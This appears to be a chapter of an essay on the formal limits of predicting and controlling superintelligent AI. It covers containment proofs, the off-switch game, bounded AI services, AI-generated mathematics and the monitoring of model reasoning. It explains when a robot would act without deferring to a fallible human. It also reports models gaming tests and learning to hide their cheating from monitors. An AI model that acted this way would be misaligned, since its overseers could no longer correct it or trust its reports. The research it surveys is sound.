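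## Can a more capable system be predicted or stopped? Formal results from 2016 onward

One premise of the argument about goals was that a superintelligence could achieve its goals despite people's objections. People might prevent that if they could predict its actions, test it for danger before running it, or rely on it not to interfere with its off switch. Since 2016, several researchers have studied these possibilities mathematically. Their proofs apply to idealised machines, and some of the conclusions people have drawn from them go well beyond what was proved.

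### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Chess ratings let anyone forecast the result of a game from earlier results alone, without looking at any moves. Under the usual Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available game points, and one rated 800 points above can expect 99%.

This works because the forecast "the stronger player will win" covers an enormous number of possible games. Each game is very unlikely, but one of them is almost certain to happen, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which. Predicting the moves is much harder, as the case of Deep Blue showed.

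In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turns this difficulty into a general proof. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so he concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" its specific actions, even if they know its final goals.

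The proof extends the point about chess to every field in which a machine surpasses people. It rules out only "consistently" predicting the machine, meaning predicting every decision. A person might still predict many decisions, just as a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Like the argument about Deep Blue, the proof applies only to people without machine aid.

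Yampolskiy infers from unpredictability that completely safe AI will never be possible. This does not follow, because safety requires knowing only that an action will be acceptable, not which action it will be. A bank can't predict how much customers will withdraw from a cash machine that holds £5,000, but it knows they won't take more than that. The hard part is finding limits that a superintelligence could not get around and that would exclude everything harmful.

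Some such limits probably exist. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought that the laws of physics would still rule out many futures, and Bostrom, who expected economics to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences. Bostrom also suggested that people might forecast the future from the values they gave the first superintelligence, provided they succeeded in giving it those values. Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules, offers less speculative support. Simpler rules can sometimes describe the large-scale pattern even when nobody can work out the fine detail without running the whole process.

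People who build a system more intelligent than themselves therefore have to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. They would like a way to test whether the design is safe.

### Why no test for harm can be perfect

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. They imagined a program called Harm that would always give a correct answer in finite time, for any program and its input. A second program would then block everything Harm marked as harmful and allow everything else.

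The proof relies on a result that Turing published in 1936, which showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Deciding this is called the halting problem. Any proposed test would be wrong about a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. That program would run forever if the test predicted that it would finish, and finish if the test predicted that it would run forever.

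Alfonseca and his colleagues then reasoned as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is never wrong.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't affect the outside world.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and the answer "harmless" means that it runs forever.
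6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. A perfect test would have to settle the conjecture to classify this HaltHarm correctly, although the program is only a few lines long and has no intelligence.

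The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues does not depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to the software on a phone. They connect it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input and could perform at least one harmful act. An ordinary laptop meets the first assumption, apart from its limited memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war, and that in practice nobody worries about this, but they doubt that we could be so relaxed about a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a machine could do, not on the halting problem.

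Rice's theorem of 1953 extends Turing's result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. For example, no general test can recognise superintelligence. No general test can determine whether a password checker accepts only one password either, but programmers still write password checkers and establish that they work.

### What the theorem leaves open

Engineers can sometimes prove how a particular program will behave, even though no test works for every program. They use formal verification for safety-critical software, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling. The same paper discusses the "busy beaver", a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, experts believed that about 40 programs with five internal states would run forever, but nobody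 had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would take in the state of the world, and people would want its help with epidemics and poverty. This is a serious practical objection about how much of a useful machine engineers could verify, which computability theory does not determine.

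A checker could also answer "unsure" when given the Goldbach program, and its operators could then refuse to run the program. Turing's result does not rule out a checker of this kind that is never wrong, but it would reject some harmless programs. The theorem does not count this as containment, because its definition requires blocking harmful programs and allowing all others. By that definition, a machine that nobody ever switches on is not contained. The paper's title therefore suggests a stronger result than most readers would take the theorem to prove.

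A checker that always answered "unsure" would be infallible but useless, so a real checker's value depends on how many useful systems it could pass. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes a trilemma in which no checker for highly expressive systems can at once be infallible, give a definite answer in every case and work in a practical amount of time. A checker that can answer "unsure" gives up definite answers in some cases to keep the other two properties.

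Real computers have finite memory, which removes the theoretical obstacle but hardly helps in practice. A program on such a computer must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle one can find out which it will do. But a memory of only a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many to examine.

### Building only what one can prove safe

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues for building AI from parts that have been proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve safety, instead of testing arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues agree that no program can test every AI for alignment, but point out that there are infinitely many designs whose alignment people can prove.

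Their example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always finishes because it does a fixed amount of calculation. In theory, one could check its output for every possible input, but even a 125-character prompt, at eight bits per character, has about 10^301 possibilities, so they suggest a filter instead. A second program, which they call a judge, examines each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects the output, the system gives a harmless standard reply. The combined system never produces an output that the judge would reject, whatever the network does.

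This guarantee holds only relative to the judge. Melo and colleagues say that writing the judge is the main difficulty, and this is the specification problem again. If the judge leaves out something people value, the filter will reliably let through outputs that damage what was left out.

The guarantee also weakens when the network becomes part of an agent. An outer program can feed each output back in as part of the next input, and this loop may never end. The judge examined only single outputs, so its approval does not cover the combined effect of a long series of them. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps and requiring the system to reach a final state. They acknowledge that stopping does not make a system aligned, but say it makes checking alignment possible in principle.

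Self-modification makes safety even harder to verify. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify a fixed system at a given moment, but shows that no general procedure can tell from this whether the system will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe through the change. He concludes that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in any way that affects what they do, can have a lasting certificate of safety. Having a second general AI supervise the first would not help, because the supervisor would need checking in the same way.

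That conclusion is too strong if it means that no particular system could stay safe and still be able to change. A program could replace itself only with versions for which it had a formally verified proof of safety. It would miss many safe improvements because it could not prove them safe, and a competitor without this rule might overtake it. Gumbau Mezquita treats such arrangements as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, which may well be large, but people could choose to make them.

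### Is advanced AI uncontrollable?

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI and that partial control is not good enough when human survival is at stake. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from a workout. He argues that none of the four can guarantee both safety and control.

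He offers a paradox against explicit control. A machine given the order "Disobey!" cannot obey without disobeying, so no machine can carry out every order that people can put into words. Like the containment theorem, this uses a single case to show that a universal demand can't be met, and it leaves just as much open. A calculator can't divide by zero, but it displays an error message and its owner still controls it. A machine that answered "Disobey!" with an error message, and still accepted correction and stopped on command, would be under control in the same way.

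Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is partly true by definition, since people decide nothing if the machine decides everything. He adds that a superintelligent adviser would be useful only if its values differed from ours, and that it would have to force those values on us or replace us with people who shared them. But an adviser can also be useful because it knows more. A doctor may want the same thing as her patient, for the patient to live, and still be worth consulting. He describes the two intermediate kinds of control as compromises between the extremes and gives no separate proof for them. The car in his own example seems to be both safe and obedient when it pulls over at the first safe place.

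Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields, including Conant and Ashby's proof that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control it. However, the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and people can stop a car engine without knowing how it works. Without a model, they could not steer a superintelligence precisely, which is a real loss but a smaller one than losing all control.

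He also argues that if an AI is safe from control by malicious people, everyone else loses control of it too. That would be true only if the AI had to treat all its users alike. A bank vault opens for some people and not others, although locks sometimes fail and somebody has to decide who gets the keys.

By the standard we applied to the containment theorem, Yampolskiy gives good reasons to think that perfect control is impossible, but he does not show that adequate control is. More convincingly, he observes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. This supports only the weak claim that a good outcome is not guaranteed, not the claim that the problem is unsolvable. He fairly quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of unsolvability covers every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it.

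He has reason to insist on certainty, because small risks accumulate. A 1% chance of irreversible disaster every year would mean a 63% chance of one within a century. At 0.01% a year, the chance over a century would be only 1%. An argument that only distinguishes perfect safety from imperfect safety treats these two cases alike.

### The off-switch game

An off switch is one of the simplest means of control, but it works only if the machine doesn't disable it. An agent may have an instrumental reason to stay in operation (see the argument about goals). In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what kind of objective would give an agent a reason to leave the switch alone.

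In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is good for her, but it is uncertain what that is. She can't write down all her preferences, but she can judge the proposed action.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.1 probability of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. The averages are:

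- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- deferring to a faultless person: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is better by 2 because she will use the switch exactly when the action would have left her worse off by 20. The switch therefore helps the robot achieve its own objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. Her decision gives the robot free information, which cannot make its choice worse on average.

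People make mistakes, however. Suppose she chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.1 × (−20) × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This falls below 7 when *e* is greater than 2/11, or about 0.18. A robot that maximises the average will then act without her.

In this example, most of the loss comes from good actions that she wrongly stops, which account for 9*e*, compared with 2*e* for bad actions that she wrongly allows. If she approved everything without looking, deferring would still be worth 7, and the robot would gain nothing by going around her. If she were overcautious, catching every harmful action but also stopping more than about 22% of the good ones, the robot would score higher by acting alone.

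At an error rate of 0.5, her decisions are no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 3.5. People could come close to that rate if they had to judge plans they didn't understand. Opaque plans therefore make a machine harder to correct, and they also give a machine of this kind less reason to accept correction.

The result also depends on the robot's confidence. In the table, a good action is still worth +10 and a harmful one −20, but the robot's estimate of the chance of harm varies.

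| Robot's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Human error rate above which acting alone scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The more certain the robot is, the better its supervisor must be for deferring to be worthwhile. In the last row, the robot prefers to act alone if the human makes any errors at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think this is always a fault. They argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to give the child an off switch. Adults might be in the toddler's position relative to a superintelligence.

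If the robot's judgement is better than the person's, acting without her gives her better results, at least by the measure used in the game. But a robot that is wrongly confident makes the same calculation. Suppose the true chance of harm is 10%, the robot estimates it at 1%, and the person errs 10% of the time. Deferring to her would be worth 7.9 and acting without her is worth 7, but the robot calculates that acting is better and goes ahead, even though she could have corrected its mistake in many of the harmful cases.

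The game also counts only the results of actions. Someone who values making her own decisions loses something when the machine ignores her, even if it is right. A designer could include that loss in the game. If being able to decide were worth 2 to her, deferring would be worth 11 − 11*e*, and the robot would defer until her error rate reached about 36%. The robot would still stop deferring beyond that rate, and somebody would have to choose how much being able to decide is worth.

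Making the robot less certain also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, and that more value is lost when the agent has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates her preferences and the machine learns from the message. A machine that faces a fully rational person never disables the switch. With a fallible person, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then not always. In the first example, the robot had a 10% doubt and would still have bypassed a person who was wrong a quarter of the time.

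The game assumes that the robot already pursues what is good for the person, so it doesn't solve the problem of giving the robot that objective. It also involves only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources might reduce the robot's reason to keep the switch. They report that Nate Soares and colleagues tried in 2015 to make an agent's acceptance of shutdown independent of such calculations, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

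### Services instead of an agent

The off-switch problem arises because the robot chooses its own actions. Eric Drexler, whose plan to confine superintelligent machines Vinge had criticised, later questioned whether superhuman ability requires such an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that it could come as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task. He called this Comprehensive AI Services.

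His main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would end once it had translated the text. It would have no goal for the state of the world next year, so it would gain nothing from staying in operation or acquiring resources. If its developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would concentrate its computing power on translation, because any other use would be waste.

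Drexler supports this with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a highly intelligent system can have a goal that ends when its task does. The instrumental reasons for gathering power apply mainly to goals with no limit in time or scope.

Drexler thought that even recursive self-improvement did not require an agent. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing a network or testing it, and AI tools could take over more and more of them. Research might become extremely fast without any single system rewriting itself. People would use the results to develop stable products, which they could test before release. Since AI services would include developing new services, he argued that an open-ended, self-modifying agent would add little value and companies would have little incentive to build one.

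Drexler's proposal of bounded services is a possible answer to the theorems about arbitrary programs, because people would choose systems with limited tasks and test each one for its purpose. Such services could still be harmful, and Drexler lists ways they could empower bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build. His argument shows that, in principle, AI could reach superhuman ability without people losing control of it.

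The usual reply is that agents are more useful. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) gives the example of an AI that receives $100,000 and is told to set up a web store and earn $1,000,000. A person could attempt this with separate services for market research, design and advertising, but would have to decide what to do at every stage. Much of an agent's appeal is that it would make those decisions too. If one shopkeeper approves every step while a rival lets an agent work through the night, the rival may win the customers. Competition could then remove human approval even if every shopkeeper would prefer to keep it.

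*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because doing so makes business sense and their users want them. It adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, so developers who want a docile tool may not get one. The commercial argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what training does to a system's goals.

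Drexler's model has room for some of these agents. He expected services to include agents with particular tasks, and a shop assistant with a fixed budget and a closing date is much closer to his translator than to a superintelligence with open-ended goals. Competition will not always favour the most autonomous system, because customers also want reliability and human guidance is part of what makes some products good.

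But he underestimated the demand for agents. According to Bryan, many people in Silicon Valley regarded 2025 as "the year of the agent". The technical step from a service to an agent is also short, since adding the kind of loop that Melo and colleagues describe can make a language model that answers one question at a time part of an agent. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, treats purely assistive tools and autonomous agents as two boundary scenarios for the economy. In 2026, AI research at Anthropic was between the two, with people supervising work that Claude partly led.

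## Machine results that people could not follow, from AlphaGo to the mathematics of 2026

People at Anthropic supervise the research that Claude partly leads, and their supervision works only to the extent that they can judge what Claude produces. Judging is harder when people cannot predict a system's actions, follow its reasons or check its results. Since 2016, AI systems have produced several results that experts could not follow at first. In most of these cases, people had some other way to tell that the result was good.

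### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther from the side than a professional would normally have played. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

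DeepMind's engineers, unlike the commentators, knew how AlphaGo had arrived at move 37. The program used one neural network, first trained on records of human games, to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. A search combined the two by trying out continuations. The first network estimated that a human player would choose move 37 about one time in 10,000, but the search chose it because the continuations looked good. This account is accurate, but it would not tell a Go player what the stone was for.

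Players worked some of that out by studying the programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players can copy a machine's opening moves without understanding them, which may account for part of the rise.

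A Go program's record of wins gives people reason to trust moves they don't understand, but only in the kinds of situations that have already come up. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo then failed to defend, and it won more than 97% of its games. Years of victories over professionals had not revealed this flaw. A strong amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

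### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it might have learned things that no human player had thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such knowledge and teach it to people.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network turns the position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns that distinguished the lists for lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the lists for lines it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They tested whether a concept was new by checking whether it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between strong human players. They tested whether it could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on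 positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in positions it had not seen.

In the last stage, four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a new set. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. The concepts had no names, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples.

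The study tested only four players, and some of their gain may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. It is still good evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge. It does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire, because the researchers had already discarded every concept they could not teach to a weaker machine. The discarded concepts may include those that are hardest for people to grasp.

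### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A month earlier, OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

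International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions claims to have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and to have answered a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. When the manuscripts appeared, mathematicians had confirmed neither result, and the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

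Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version written in Lean, a proof-checking language. OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain mistakes. The collection therefore mixes checked proofs with plausible drafts, and its size alone is a poor measure of how much mathematics it adds.

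Even a checked proof may not be new. Experts who closely read OpenAI's August batch, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not who had the idea first or whether the question was worth asking.

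Outsiders also lacked information that OpenAI could have given them. The company did not publish the prompts or name the model, although the advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose both, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This kind of opacity results from secrecy rather than superhuman intelligence, and a company can end it by publishing more.

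### A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution, so much of number theory depends on the answer.

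In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and had failed, but had produced a new related result. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) summarises his account, in which he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

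He released no ordinary paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost 600 days to finish, and would probably not understand it at the end. (Many reports also mention 250,000 pages, a figure from a joke for which Alpöge later apologised.)

Lean passes every proof to a small program called the kernel, which checks each inference against a few fixed rules of logic. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, this is literal, old-fashioned computation, unlike the statistical methods of a language model. The kernel rejects an invalid argument, however persuasive it is. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in different languages, and these versions are unlikely to share a bug.

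A valid proof would not settle the Riemann hypothesis if it proved the wrong statement. Mathematicians had settled the formal statement beforehand, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could make the problem easier by rewording it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement, which was part of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. It covers every zero except the negative even integers and the number 1. The true zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

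Volunteers checked all this within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that the usual foundations of mathematics are consistent. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

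The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) published a log of his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and one independent checker verified it in just over three minutes. Sutherland also verified a similar theorem for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, though the name "Generalised Riemann Hypothesis" sometimes refers to a broader claim. He ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, an Anthropic product. That would be a concern if nobody else had checked the proof, but he posted the files for anyone to test, and dozens of people have compiled the code themselves.

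Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that for the proof to be wrong, all of these programs would need unnoticed bugs that happened to let it through. That is far less likely than an error in a long paper that two or three referees have read.

The proof also confirms one of OpenAI's claims from October, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The claim follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, so it is true whether or not OpenAI's own argument is sound.

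### Certified but not yet understood

Press reports disagree about the status of the proof. Common Dreams still called it unverified in an article about events more than a week after the announcement, though the certificate had appeared on 21 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute issued the newest authoritative statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), on 4 December. The institute describes the announced proof as "found and formally verified" and expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It has not awarded its million-dollar prize for solving the problem. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

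So the hypothesis is almost certainly true, and nobody can yet fully explain why. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that the computer is far pickier than he is, so an argument that satisfies it will very probably satisfy him too, but that he still has to do the work of understanding it. Others were less patient. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several reactions, including the complaint of Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof does not answer it. Eugenia Cheng compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling the flight mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

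Mathematicians have previously accepted proofs that were too long to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. But they devised the strategy themselves and used the machine only to check a large number of cases. In Alpöge's proof, parts of the strategy are also unfamiliar, even to him.

Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* quotes Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, as writing that the proof was completed with the help of "an alien mind that we don’t understand". Nobody knows in detail how Claude found its arguments, as Wang suggests, but they are written in a language with exact rules, and people can examine them. Terence Tao expects this to take time and notes that there is at least a human author to consult. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft explanation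 of the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Brian Conrey, a specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that he expects someone to find simpler ways to prove it.

Failing to understand a result for a few weeks is weak evidence that it is beyond human understanding. Professional mathematicians often need years to absorb another person's difficult proof. If specialists were still lost after a decade of trying, the comparison with a dog's mind would be more convincing.

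### Decisions without a fixed standard

The Riemann proof is reassuring in one respect, because people had excellent grounds for accepting a result from a system whose reasoning they could not follow. They had those grounds because mathematicians had fixed the statement and the rules of inference before the proof existed, so Claude could not change what would count as success, however clever it was.

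Suppose instead that a government is at war and an AI system advises it to refuse a ceasefire, because a better one will be available in the spring. A checker for this advice would first need a definition of "better". Citizens disagree about how many lives a province is worth, and many would refuse to name a number. The checker would then need premises about the enemy's intentions and the mood of its army, none of which could be treated as axioms. The steps from the premises to the conclusion would be probable rather than certain. And if the government refused the ceasefire, nobody could observe what would have happened if it had accepted.

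Economic policy is slightly easier to check, since some of its goals are already written down. Many central banks aim for inflation of about 2%, and anyone can see whether they achieve it. But the inflation rate is only a proxy for the public's welfare, and a system could meet the target by causing mass unemployment.

Officials could still examine such advice. They could check the arithmetic, ask for the sources, give the same question to an independently built system and test whether the advice changed when irrelevant details did. They could also score the system's short-term forecasts over several years. These checks would catch many errors, but a good record would help less with a decision unlike any in it, and major wars and financial crises are rare and differ greatly from one another. KataGo's record was far longer than any adviser's will be, and it still didn't reveal a serious weakness.

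A system might also be much better at mathematics than at statecraft, because companies can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers but have no comparable set of wars with known best decisions. Understanding AI suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky takes a darker view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which includes making better AI.

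These opinions are compatible. Systems could become superhuman at testable tasks, including AI research, before they were any good at other tasks. In the meantime, their results in mathematics might lead people to trust them too much on policy questions, where Lean cannot check their answers.

### Reading a model's reasons

When people can't check a decision by its result, they might try to judge it by its reasons. Developers currently learn about these reasons mainly from what a model writes while it works and from what happens inside its network.

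The text that a reasoning model writes before it answers is often revealing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a weaker model read a stronger one's reasoning on programming tasks. The stronger model sometimes cheated, such as by changing a program so that it passed its tests without doing its job, and sometimes wrote that it meant to. The weaker model caught much more of the cheating when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers can therefore destroy this source of information by training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

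A model's written reasoning may also omit what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. A reader who relied on the written reasoning would usually have misunderstood why the model gave its answer.

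OpenAI has since reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. For its October manuscripts, the company published only summaries of the unreleased model's reasoning, and only for ten of the 372 families. A summary can help a mathematician see where an idea came from, but it is much less useful for finding signs that a model was pursuing a different goal.

Researchers also study internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside a network while it works, as Gurnee and colleagues did in July 2026. The AlphaZero study also took this approach. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, used it to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of components approximated the sum while another calculated the last digit, 5, and the model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked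 the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text, separately from learning to add.

So people can discover reasons that a model does not report. But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account from this method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they used short prompts and a small model. Nobody has produced a comparable account of how a model arrived at an argument as long as the Riemann proof. Even a complete trace might run to millions of steps, which someone would then have to understand.

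### Weak supervisors and strong models

Human ratings will be unreliable for training models that know much more than the raters. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a small version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a weak model in place of the human. They trained the weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

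The stronger model could have learned to copy the mistakes. To measure how far it did, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the two models survived the bad teaching:

share recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, then the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or half. The strong model outperforms the weak model that supplied its labels because those labels mostly indicated which of its existing abilities to use.

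GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping confident answers that the teacher disagreed with. GPT-4 usually recovered only about 10% on the task closest to commercial practice, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

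Burns and colleagues pointed out that their experiment was easier than the real problem in some ways. GPT-4's training data included much human text about similar tasks, but no such text exists for tasks that no human can do. A future model might also be better at imitating its supervisor's errors. Rewarding a model for overruling its supervisor helps only when the model is right, as in the off-switch game.

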